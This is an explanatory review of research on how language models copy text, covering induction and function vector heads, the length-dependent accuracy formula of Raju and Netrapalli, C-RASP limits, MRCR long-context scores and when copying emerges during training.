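Models tend to copy the nearest example on certain prompts, and the strength of this tendency also depends on how the prompt presents the rule. When short codes replaced the endings, Pythia 2.8B's P(copy) fell from 73% to 38%, so with codes it preferred the correct answer. The ranking of the six models tested this way stayed the same. In a version with real nouns from Southern Quechua, most models did much worse when the tokenizer merged parts of the word with its endings.

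### Which part of the prompt determines the answer

To find out which parts of the prompt the models were using, Yang, Guo and colleagues blocked attention to one part at a time. In the example above, the two most important parts are "um" in the nearest example and "many" in the question.

With the full prompt, Pythia 2.8B made the copied form about 8 times as probable as the correct one (geometric mean over prompts). Blocking attention to the nearest example's ending made the correct form about 13 times as probable as the copied one. Qwen3 8B made the correct form much more probable with the full prompt, but blocking attention to the requested description made the copied form about 4 times as probable as the correct one. Blocking attention to unrelated lines made little difference.

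The models that preferred copying still used the question to find a combination already in the prompt, but they could rarely form a new one. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a model's internal state at the requested description with the state from a prompt that asked for the opposite, such as "one" instead of "many". The Pythia models then wrote the right form 59% to 69% of the time if the prompt already contained an example of the resulting combination, and at most 8% of the time if it did not.

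### The order in which the abilities appear

The developers of OLMo-2-7B saved copies of the model throughout training, which allowed the team to see when it learned each part of the task:

| Result | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the requested word | 11 billion |
| Gives the right first ending on its own | 76 billion |
| Writes at least half of the combinations shown in the prompt | 224 billion |
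| Gives the right second ending on its own | 338 billion |
| Depends more on the requested description than on the nearest example | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the missing form first more often than chance | 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing form at least 15% of the time | 3.6 trillion |

The model learned the parts long before it could combine them. Its answers also began to depend more on the question than on the nearest example while its accuracy was still below chance, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this change.

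Seven of the 17 training runs ended with above-chance accuracy. In each of these seven, the question became the stronger influence for the first time either before accuracy rose above chance or at the same saved checkpoint. In one of them, an older OLMo model, the stronger influence then kept changing until after accuracy had risen. None of the ten unsuccessful runs made a lasting switch to the question as the stronger influence.

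However, the order is not fixed. With codes instead of endings, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy rose at about the same time as the switch. When the researchers trained Pythia 1.4B directly on the task, both changes came within the first 20 steps. The long delay in ordinary training may therefore occur because web text rarely requires this kind of combination.

### What training transfers

Yang, Guo and colleagues then tried to teach the skill. They continued training SmolLM2-1.7B on ordinary text but replaced 3% of it with artificial documents that, much like the test, defined endings and used them. After 50 million tokens, P(copy) fell from 82% to almost zero, and the model wrote 56% of the missing forms correctly. By the end of the billion-token run, it wrote nearly all of them correctly. Natural passages that defined a term and used it later had no such effect.

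In a smaller model, the documents worked equally well when every requested combination already appeared on another word, so the model did not need to practise missing combinations to produce them. Practice in answering questions from definitions in the text seems to have been enough.

Discouraging copying was not enough to make the smaller model produce the correct forms. The team penalised ten of its attention heads for attending to the nearest example's ending. Their attention to that ending fell almost to zero, but the model still wrote none of the missing forms.

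Five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters learned the endings task almost perfectly, but they showed no reliable gain on other tests of combining instructions, and two of the models got worse on one of those tests.

A second kind of training had the opposite result. A language model rewrote real documents as exercises that define a label or rule and then ask a question about it. After training on these exercises, SmolLM2-1.7B was tested on classifying texts with made-up labels. For example, a prompt might use "zup" for questions about places. Training on the exercises instead of the original documents raised accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on TREC, a set of questions, by 17.2 on DBpedia and by 3.7 on Yahoo. The exercises did not change the model's performance on the endings task.

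A model that learns to apply one kind of definition from a prompt may therefore not have learned to apply others. The near-perfect scores are also less surprising because the artificial documents had the same form as the test.

### Induction heads and task-encoding heads

If copying and applying a rule are different, they may depend on different attention heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task the examples demonstrate.

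Researchers find function vector heads by recording an attention head's average output on prompts with correct examples of a task, such as matching countries to their capitals. They then shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and replace the head's output on this prompt with the recorded average. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A high score means the head can supply information about the task that the shuffled examples do not.

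The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. But heads that ranked high on one score usually ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads (about 10 to 205 of the 1,024 in Pythia 6.9B) and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling function vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Disabling induction heads still reduced accuracy more than disabling random ones.

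That harm could have come from heads that do both jobs. So in a second experiment, the researchers disabled induction heads but left the top 2% of function vector heads intact, then disabled function vector heads but left the top 2% of induction heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads still reduced accuracy greatly. The paper gives the accuracies in graphs, so the exact size of the drops is less clear than the pattern.

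This seems to conflict with Crosbie and Shutova's finding that Llama-3-8B relied on its induction heads to label letter patterns. The conflict may arise because some of those heads also encoded the task. The tasks also differ, since finding a repeated pair of letters depends directly on matching tokens, while naming a capital does not.

The comparison also favours function vector heads because of how Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads. They chose function vector heads by their effect on answers (though on different tasks from those in the final test), but induction heads only by where they attend. A head that attends to the right place may contribute little to the answer.

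The choice of measure can reverse the result. Olsson and colleagues had measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By this measure, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. Induction heads may therefore help a model continue a long text but contribute little to learning a task from ten examples.

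In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no induction head had started as a function vector head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may help models develop the more abstract function vector mechanism. Removing induction heads during training would test this more directly.

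Yang, Guo and colleagues disabled 16 induction heads in Pythia 2.8B during the endings task. The model then wrote 56% of the combinations in the prompt correctly, down from 81%, and 11% of the combinations missing from the prompt, up from 5%. As with the attention penalty, the model became worse at copying but not much better at applying the rule.

### The ability to copy and the tendency to copy

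The ability to copy text on request is different from a tendency to copy it when the task calls for something else, and a model can have both. In Chen and colleagues' test, TinyLlama-1.1B completed random strings about as well as the best models. In the endings task, its P(copy) was 90%, and it ranked the correct form first for only 2 of 320 prompts.

A model with a weak tendency to copy may still copy poorly. Qwen3-8B almost never preferred the copied form in the endings task, but the Qwen3-8B that Wen and colleagues trained to copy still failed on many repetitive strings. Training a model not to repeat its examples could make it worse at quoting, so developers need to measure both how readily it copies and how accurately.

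### Copying in reasoning

Models also copy unasked when they reason about long documents. In July 2026, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, measured how much of a model's reasoning repeats the prompt. If the reasoning has m tokens, it contains m − n + 1 runs of n consecutive tokens, and the overlap rate is

overlap = (number of these runs that also occur in the prompt) / (m − n + 1)

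In one test, seven models attempted arithmetic problems that took 10 to 20 steps and were hidden among irrelevant statements about numbers. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, between 20.0% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 43.7% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the three-token runs in a model's output came from the prompt. All seven models copied more as the prompts grew. At 64,000 tokens, the rate was 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus. More than half of Qwen3.5-9B's ten-token runs also came from the prompt at that length, so it was copying longer passages too.

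DeepSeek-V3.2 solved fewer problems and used more reasoning tokens when it copied more. When its ten-token overlap was below 40%, it solved 55% to 64% of the problems and used about 21,000 reasoning tokens. At higher overlap, its accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while its reasoning grew to over 58,000 tokens. Harder problems could cause both more copying and more errors, but the pattern remained among problems with similar numbers of steps.

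A high overlap rate does not show that a model is failing to reason. Suppose a prompt reads "Mia has 14 red pens and 6 blue pens. How many pens does she have?" One model answers "Mia has 14 red pens and 6 blue pens, so 20." If each word and number is one token and punctuation does not count, seven of the answer's nine three-token runs also appear in the prompt, an overlap of 78%. Another model guesses "There are probably 12", which has an overlap of zero. The first model's overlap is high because it copied the facts it needed before adding them correctly.

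Some overlap also occurs by chance. A longer prompt contains more distinct three-token runs, so an ordinary phrase in the reasoning is more likely to match one of them. The rate could therefore rise with prompt length even if the reasoning stayed the same. Runs of ten tokens are much less likely to match by chance.

Which parts of the prompt a model copies matters more. Fang and colleagues generated the problems with a program, so they knew which statements were relevant. DeepSeek-V3.2 repeated more of the relevant statements and fewer of the irrelevant ones in its correct solutions than in its incorrect solutions. Five of the six other models also copied more selectively when they were right. The exception, Claude Opus 4.5, copied little whether or not it was right.

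The team then used overlap in training. They rewarded Qwen3.5-9B for correct answers and, in some versions, also for repeating relevant text or for avoiding irrelevant text. These are its average scores on four other benchmarks with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens:

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 78.5 |
| Also a reward for repeating relevant text | 73.4 |
| Also a penalty for repeating irrelevant text | 72.0 |
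| Both the reward and the penalty | 81.3 |

Fang and colleagues think the reward alone encouraged the model to copy everything, while the penalty by itself discouraged it from using the prompt. If copying were only a symptom of poor reasoning, we would expect the penalty alone to help. To judge copying in ordinary documents, someone first has to mark the relevant passages, because the overlap rate alone doesn't identify them.

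## How accuracy changes with length

When a researcher makes a copy test longer, the source string and the output grow together, so a fall in accuracy could come from either. A longer source contains more places that the model can confuse with one another, and a longer output gives it more chances to write a wrong token. In real prompts, the length of the text around the source also varies. An agent that copies a 40-character key may have to find it among 100,000 tokens of other material.

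A researcher can vary these lengths separately. Asking for only the last ten letters of longer and longer strings lengthens the source but not the output. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, keeping ten disks and asking for the first 100 moves instead of the first 10 lengthens only the output. Putting the same short string into longer and longer documents changes only the surrounding text.

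### A formula for errors that build up

Raju and Netrapalli derived a formula for how the rate of perfect answers falls as a task gets longer. They write the length as c, which can be the length of the input or of the output, because in their tasks the work grows in proportion to one or both. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Compare the model with an imaginary one that never makes a mistake. Before choosing a token, each computes a vector, and the difference between the two vectors is the model's error at that step.
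2. A small error does no harm, because the output layer still picks the nearest token, which is the right one. The model writes a wrong token only if the error is longer than some threshold τ. The whole answer is therefore correct if the largest error along the way stays below τ.
3. Assume that this largest error has q independent components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. Raju and Netrapalli interpret q as roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.
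4. Attention should ignore most of the text at each step, but in practice it gives irrelevant tokens a little weight. If the resulting errors all push in the same direction, their sum grows in proportion to c, and v = σ²c², where σ is a constant.
5. The average squared error is then qσ²c². Dividing it by τ² gives rc², where r = qσ²/τ² is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt.

The accuracy is the probability that the squared error is below τ²:

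accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The formula looks forbidding, but for q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

If r is 0.0001, then at length 100, rc² is 1 and the accuracy is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. The table compares this curve with the curve for independent errors, where every token has the same chance of being wrong. It uses a chance of 0.46%, which makes the two curves agree at length 100.

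| Length | Errors that build up | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,600 | 0.4% | 0.07% |

When errors build up, accuracy stays close to 100% at first and then drops quickly, so a short test can greatly overestimate accuracy at longer lengths. Someone who measured 98% at length 50 and assumed independent errors would predict 93% at length 200, but the formula for errors that build up gives 22%.

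Raju and Netrapalli report that the assumption of independent errors fits their data poorly. They also reject it on theoretical grounds. The parameters that control attention don't change during generation, so a faulty key computed for an early token can disturb every later step.

At very long lengths, the order in the table reverses, because accuracy falls exponentially if errors are independent but only as a power of c under the formula. The paper's main text gives this power as c^(−2αq), where α is 1 if errors reinforce one another completely and ½ if they are unrelated. The expansion in the appendix gives c^(−αq). With q = 2 and α = 1, doubling the length should eventually divide accuracy by 16 according to the main text and by 4 according to the appendix. The example confirms the appendix, since accuracy falls by a factor of 3.7 between lengths 200 and 400 and by a factor of 3.98 between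 800 and 1,600.

### Eight tasks and one failure

The tests covered eight tasks and three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning on. The published values of r and q make it possible to calculate the length at which each fitted curve falls to 50%:

| Task | Unit of length | Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | List elements | 67 | 72 | 174 |
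| Repeatedly multiply and add | Steps | 104 | 51 | 195 |
| Find the largest sum without using neighbouring numbers | List elements | 90 | 55 | 85 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Moves | 69 | 37 | 130 |
| Add two numbers | Digits in each | 20 | 19 | No valid fit |
| Add by a prescribed method | Digits in each | 27 | 36 | 46 |
| Add two binary numbers | Digits in each | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| Multiply by 7,869 | Digits in the other number | 8 | 8 | 12 |

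These models date from 2025, so the lengths are a poor guide to current ones. The differences between tasks are more informative. All three models did worse on binary addition than on decimal addition, even though carrying is simpler in binary and a binary number is far smaller than a decimal number with the same number of digits. Raju and Netrapalli think models make errors when they have to pick out a few tokens among many similar ones, and binary numbers contain only two kinds of digit. They also had Flash turn numbers into polynomials before multiplying, which labeled each digit with its place. This raised the 50% length from 8 digits to 17, according to the fitted curves.

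The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different methods for numbers of different lengths, in which case no single r and q could describe its accuracy. They wrote a second prompt that avoided the word "addition" and prescribed seven steps, such as splitting the numbers into digits, reversing the digits and pairing them up. With this prompt, Pro's accuracy followed the formula. The formula had a smaller error on list reversal, where it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists.

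The good fits are stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for its cause. The formula fits as well on average with α = ½ as with α = 1, and the best-fitting value is 0.74, so the data do not show whether the errors reinforce one another. Raju and Netrapalli prefer α = 1 because it gives small values of q, which are easier to interpret as a number of competing tokens.

Even those values are hard to interpret in some tasks if q is the number of competing tokens. Binary addition has only one possible wrong digit at each place, yet q is 9.5 for Flash and 8.1 for Pro. When Pro adds by the prescribed method, q is 0.56, and there can't be about half a competing token. Wrong tokens in the reasoning might explain the high values, but not the low one.

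The results weaken the explanation that models fail on long puzzles because their reasoning collapses. Shojaee and colleagues suggested this after finding that models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed once the puzzle passed a certain size. Raju and Netrapalli gave the models a simple rule for finding every move, which left little to reason about, and accuracy still collapsed. Small errors in carrying out the rule would be enough to cause this.

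Copying was not among the eight tasks, and the formula may not apply to every task on strings. Dai and Fan found that Claude Fable 5's counting accuracy fell from at least 80% to at most 20% between 313 and 345 identical items. Under the formula with q = 2 and r = 0.0001, the same fall would happen more gradually, between lengths 79 and 212. Matching the steepness of the counting drop would require a q of about 150, which is too large to represent a small number of competing tokens.

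### Programs that work at every length

The error formula describes how accuracy falls but not whether a model has learned a method that would work at any length. Huang and colleagues developed a theory of this in 2025, which Veitsman and colleagues applied to copying and look-up tasks. It uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble what a transformer can do. The version used here allows a program to

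- check which token stands at a place
- look back a fixed number of places
- check whether a place falls in a regular cycle, such as every second place
- count the places so far that meet a condition
- add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions

Suppose the source is "k q a f" and the task is to give the token that follows "q". At each position, the program records the token just before it. It then finds the pairs of neighbouring tokens, which are "k q", "q a" and "a f". Finally, it writes "a", the token that completes the pair starting with "q". This is content matching with an induction head, written as a program. To find the token before "q", the program looks for a pair that ends with "q" and writes "k".

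If q occurs twice, as in "k q a f q m", both "q a" and "q m" are in the list of pairs. A program can still find what follows the first q by marking the first occurrence of each token and using only pairs that start with a marked occurrence. Later tokens don't affect which occurrence came first, so the marks never have to change.

The last occurrence is harder to find, because another q may follow any given one. A C-RASP program can count the q's up to each position and the total at the end of the prompt, but it cannot search for an earlier position whose count equals the total. Veitsman and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program of this kind can solve the task for every string.

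C-RASP also cannot express copying for strings with repeated tokens. In the proof, one person has the source string and sends a message to another, who must continue the copy. For any task that C-RASP can express, the message only needs to grow with the logarithm of the string's length, because a program uses a fixed number of counts. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits, but a source of 1,000 random binary digits contains 1,000 bits, so the counts cannot encode it. If every token is different, the string can be reconstructed from its pairs of neighbouring tokens, but it cannot be longer than the number of tokens in the alphabet.

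Huang and colleagues proved that if a program exists for a task, a transformer trained by an idealised procedure will also perform the task correctly on inputs longer than those in training. The proof covers transformers without a positional encoding and those with absolute positions, where each place has its own learned vector. Only experiments support the extension to RoPE and the reverse claim, that transformers fail to generalise when no program exists.

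A transformer can still copy repetitive strings up to a fixed length, but it must be larger or have larger parameter values as that length grows. The theory also does not rule out copying most random strings beyond the training length, as some of Jelassi and colleagues' models did, because random strings rarely contain the same long substring twice.

### Looking to the left and to the right

Veitsman and colleagues tested ten tasks on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion, in versions with and without training to follow instructions. In the look-up tasks, the prompt ends with a token, and the model has to give its neighbour on the left or the right. These are the correct answers for some of their strings:

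| Task | String | Left or backward | Right or forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up u, which occurs once | ns0w6up9v8 | 6 | p |
| Look up the first 0 | q50008b6v503 | 5 | 0 |
| Look up the last 0 | q50008b6v503 | 5 | 3 |
| Copy different tokens | Syb5DEHihO | OhiHED5byS | Syb5DEHihO |
| Copy repeated tokens | 9975813713 | 3173185799 | 9975813713 |

The strings had 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens, with 1,500 strings at each length for each of three random seeds. In C-RASP, if a program exists for one direction, one also exists for the other. But all the models were more accurate to the right than to the left and forward than backward, at every length and with every prompt. The gap was smaller in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

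The models also departed from the theory on repeated tokens. They copied repeated tokens forward almost perfectly, although no program exists for that task, and did poorly at finding the neighbour of a first occurrence, which does have one. The theory concerns inputs longer than those in training, and fifty tokens is very short for a model trained on documents thousands of tokens long, so the copying result doesn't contradict it.

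The models' poor look-up is a more serious departure, because they failed on short strings at a task transformers can learn to do at any length. Output length cannot explain why look-up was harder than copying, since look-up needs one correct token and copying needs up to 50. Ordinary text probably trains a model much more to continue a repeated passage than to find the neighbour of one particular occurrence.

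A more practical test used lists of 10 to 25 changes to a software project, each with a random seven-character code. To undo the changes, the model had to list them from newest to oldest, as in the prompt. To apply them to another version of the software, it had to reverse that order. The Llama models were almost perfect in the original order but made more mistakes in reverse. The Qwen models got at most about 10% right, even with five changes.

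### Five hundred tokens of nonsense Latin

To test longer strings, Veitsman and colleagues made 1,500 paragraphs of about 500 tokens from Lorem Ipsum, the nonsense Latin designers use as filler. They shuffled words within sentences and repeated some words and sentences. The models had copied recent scientific papers of the same length perfectly with the same prompts, so length alone could not explain any errors.

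The researchers wanted to know where mistakes begin, so they kept only outputs of roughly the right length, aligned them with the source and found each place where a correct stretch ended, rather than reporting the share of perfect copies. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the source.

In one example, the source ended with "tempora magnam" and a full stop, but "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph. After "magnam", the model wrote "velit neque" and then repeated most of a sentence before it stopped. Across all the models, nearly every mistake began at an ambiguous token.

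Content matching would produce this result, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. With the Llama tokenizer, a paragraph had about 72 different tokens, 32 of them ambiguous. An ambiguous token occurs at least twice, so these 32 could easily have filled most of the 500 places, and many mistakes would then have started at them by chance. A stronger test would compare the error rate per place for ambiguous and unambiguous tokens. The models also copied many ambiguous tokens correctly, perhaps by using more than one earlier token to find the right position.

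### What fine-tuning changes

If the weaknesses came from ordinary training rather than the architecture, fine-tuning on the task should remove them. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and absolute positions, on each task with sequences of up to 100 tokens, then tested it on sequences of 101 to 200 tokens. They shifted the position numbers at random during training so that the position vectors used in the test would already be trained. In the look-up tests, they put every occurrence of the requested token in the first half of the string, far from the question.

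| Task | C-RASP program | Prompted models, 10–50 tokens | Fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, 101–200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a token that occurs once | Yes | Good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect in both directions |
| Look up the first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect in both directions |
| Look up the last occurrence | No | Poor | Some errors |
| Copy different tokens | Yes | Good forward, worse backward | Perfect in both directions |
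| Copy repeated tokens | No | Almost perfect forward, worse backward | Some errors |

The results match the theory in every row. The model learned all ten tasks at the training lengths, so it made errors only on longer sequences. Fine-tuning also largely removed the difference between left and right, which suggests that this difference came from the original training.

The researchers traced this difference to attention heads. An anti-induction head, the mirror image of an induction head, attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token before it, which a previous-token head has already stored at that position. Disabling the induction heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, and disabling the anti-induction heads did the reverse. Before fine-tuning, the induction heads were stronger than the anti-induction heads, but training on backward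 copying strengthened the anti-induction heads.

Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-2, which is an old model. Their evidence on RoPE comes from small transformers trained from scratch on sequences of up to 50 tokens and tested on up to 150. With absolute positions, these models behaved as the theory predicts on all ten tasks. With RoPE, models trained to copy strings of distinct tokens did not copy longer strings perfectly. The researchers got perfect copies only by training a model to look up a single neighbouring token and then running it once for each token. RoPE models can therefore represent a general solution, but the models trained on copying did not learn it.

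Changing the positional encoding can also let a model exceed these limits, as Guo et al. and Wen et al. showed with repetitive strings.

### Finding and repeating one passage in a long text

In all these tests, the source made up most of the prompt. MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) measures how well a model copies a short source from a very long text. It first appeared in Google's report on Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI later published its own version. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) describes how the test works. The prompt is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. Some requests are identical, such as several for a riddle about cars, but each gets a different answer. At the end, the model has to repeat one of these answers, for example the sixth riddle about cars, with a random code in front.

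To answer, the model has to count the riddles about cars, find the right one and copy it. The 8-needle version contains eight identical requests. That number and the typical length of an answer stay the same as the conversation grows, so mainly the amount of surrounding text changes.

A reply without the required code scores 0. Otherwise, the scoring program uses a function from Python's standard library that finds matching stretches in two texts and calculates

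score = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. If the correct riddle has 400 characters and the model leaves out a 40-character line, the score is 2 × 360 / 760, or 95%. Exact match would give 0. A model that returns the wrong riddle will usually score something too, because any two English texts share some letters and words. An average of 75% could therefore mean that three quarters of the replies were perfect or that most had small mistakes.

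Scores on this test have risen quickly. In September 2025, Mai and Attia reported results for 11 models on conversations of up to 128,000 words. The best, Palmyra X5 from the company Writer, scored 26%. GPT-4.1 scored 21%, but got 97% on multiple-choice questions about whole novels in the same study. Answering a question about a long text was evidently much easier than repeating one passage from it.

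By March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) listed scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6, 37% for GPT-5.4 and 25% for Gemini 3 Pro on the 8-needle version at around a million tokens. The later scores below come from OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and from Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About GPT-5.5*, which takes its figures from OpenAI.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
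|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by almost 18 percentage points when the conversation roughly doubled in length, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by less than 4. Astra averaged 100.0% in the shorter range, so under this scoring rule it must have reproduced nearly every character of the requested passages.

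Comparisons between companies are less reliable. A real drop from 76% to 32% between Claude 4.6 and 4.7 would be surprising, and different settings may explain much of the gap. In its own table, OpenAI used each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, which could also make a model's score higher than it would be in a test at one fixed setting.

MRCR requires a model to copy only a short piece of varied text from a long conversation, so a model with a near-perfect score may still be unable to copy a million tokens. Once the model has found the beginning of the text, the last few words it copied usually determine the next one. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on conversations of more than half a million tokens, but in Wen and colleagues' tests it often failed to copy repetitive strings of a few thousand tokens.

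## How accuracy changes with model size and training

GPT-6 Astra repeats passages from long conversations far more accurately than GPT-5.4 did, but comparing two commercial models can't show why, because the newer one may be larger, have better training data or use a different design. To separate these causes, researchers use families of open models such as Pythia, whose models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained every model on the same text. They also published checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training.

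### A sudden improvement early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model gains from context, they took its loss on the 500th token of a text and subtracted its loss on the 50th:

in-context learning score = average of (loss on token 500 − loss on token 50)

Later tokens are easier to predict because the model has more preceding text to use, so the score is normally negative. A lower score is better. In parts of the paper, the subtraction is reversed and the numbers are positive. The two token positions are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

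In models with at least two layers, the gap between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) for the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had grown to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there. With a gap of 0.4 nats, a model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, comparing geometric means. The final gap was about the same in models of very different sizes.

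Induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Content matching would produce both changes.

One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, did not improve suddenly. Olsson and colleagues changed the attention keys so that each could mix the current token with the previous one, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. With this change, one-layer models also improved suddenly, and deeper models improved earlier than before. This is good evidence that induction heads caused the improvement in small models. For large models, the evidence is mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as the improvement, sometimes with only 15 checkpoints to compare.

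Copying may have kept improving after the score became constant. If a model's losses on the two tokens fall from 3.4 and 3.0 to 2.4 and 2.0, the score stays the same although both predictions are better. The score is also a poor measure of whether a model can copy 1,000 tokens without a mistake, because most tokens in ordinary text are not part of a long copy.

### Repeated lists of nouns

Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, tested copying more directly. Their models read a short story in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. They measured each noun's surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, and calculated

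repeat surprisal = 100% × (average surprisal in the second list) / (average surprisal in the first list)

leaving out the first noun of each list. A score of 100% means that the first list did not help at all. These are the median results for lists of ten nouns:

| Second list | GPT-2 | Transformer trained on Wikitext-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Same nouns, same order | 2% | 88% |
| Same nouns, shuffled | 58% | 92% |
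| New nouns | 96% | 99% |

Both models have 12 layers and a little over 100 million parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. GPT-2 was trained on about 8 million web documents, and the other model was trained on Wikitext-103, a much smaller collection of Wikipedia articles. The two collections also differ in style, and the models use different tokenizers, so the amount of text may not be the only cause.

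Among models trained on the smaller collection, the deeper ones were more sensitive to word order. A three-layer model had a repeat surprisal of 85% whether or not the second list was shuffled, so it predicted which words would repeat but not their order. With 12 layers, surprisal was about 5% lower when the order stayed the same. The deeper models also had more parameters, so the difference could be due to depth or parameter count.

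Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, tested eight Pythia models at 18 checkpoints each on text in which a list of three nouns appears twice. They reported how much the loss fell from the first appearance to the second, as a fraction of the first loss. All eight models began to improve after about 1 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. The six larger models levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, just over 1% of training, and the two smallest at around 20 billion.

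By the end of training, the reduction was about 80% in the models with 14 and 31 million parameters and close to 100% in most of the others. In the 70-million-parameter model, it was 62% on the first noun and 95% on the last. Models above a few hundred million parameters had almost no room left to improve on this test.

The improvement was fast relative to the full training run, but its exact shape is unclear because the only checkpoints in this period were at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens.

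A large reduction in loss also doesn't guarantee an exact copy. If a noun has a surprisal of 12 bits in the first list, a 95% reduction leaves 0.6 bits, which is a probability of 66%. If each of the three nouns has this probability, the model would get all three right only 29% of the time at temperature 1, but every time at temperature 0.

The same study used a set of nouns that people had rated for concreteness and compared the 500 most concrete, such as "whisky", with the 500 most abstract, such as "spirituality". When retrieval first appeared, the reduction in loss was 7 to 17 percentage points larger for concrete nouns. At the end of training, a gap of 2 to 6 points remained in the three smallest models. Armeni and colleagues suggest that concrete nouns occur in a narrower range of contexts, where repetition is more likely, but they did not test this. A pure copying rule would work equally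 well for any word, so the early gap suggests that the models had not yet fully learned one.

### Exact copying after the loss has levelled off

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, used a harder test. Each prompt contains 50 sequences of random tokens, about 900 tokens in total. Every sequence has its own 12-token beginning and 6-token ending. The prompt then repeats one of the beginnings, and the model must write the six tokens that followed it earlier. Answers are scored by exact match.

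Researchers trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, three times from different random starting points. The training loss had largely levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. The in-context learning score, which measures how well the models use context, had stopped improving even earlier, after about 1.85 billion tokens.

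Lv and colleagues compare this to grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly and only much later begins to succeed on new data. The comparison is loose because experiments on grokking usually repeat a small dataset many times, while a language model sees most of its text once and never fits it perfectly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cautions that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking apply to language models.

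The comparison with grokking led to an experiment with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and is known to help with grokking. Applying dropout to attention moved the surge from 15 billion tokens to 10 billion and raised the final accuracy.

### What determines the timing

Training updates a model's parameters after each batch of text. Lv and colleagues tried three batch sizes and found that copying developed after about 38,000 updates in every case, although the largest batch used four times as many tokens as the smallest. They concluded that the development of copying depends on the number of updates rather than the amount of text.

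Later work found that both matter. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with many combinations of batch size and context length, and added existing Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. The number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form closely followed

N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

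where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size therefore increases the number of tokens needed by about 55% and reduces the number of updates by about 23%. Model size did not significantly improve the prediction.

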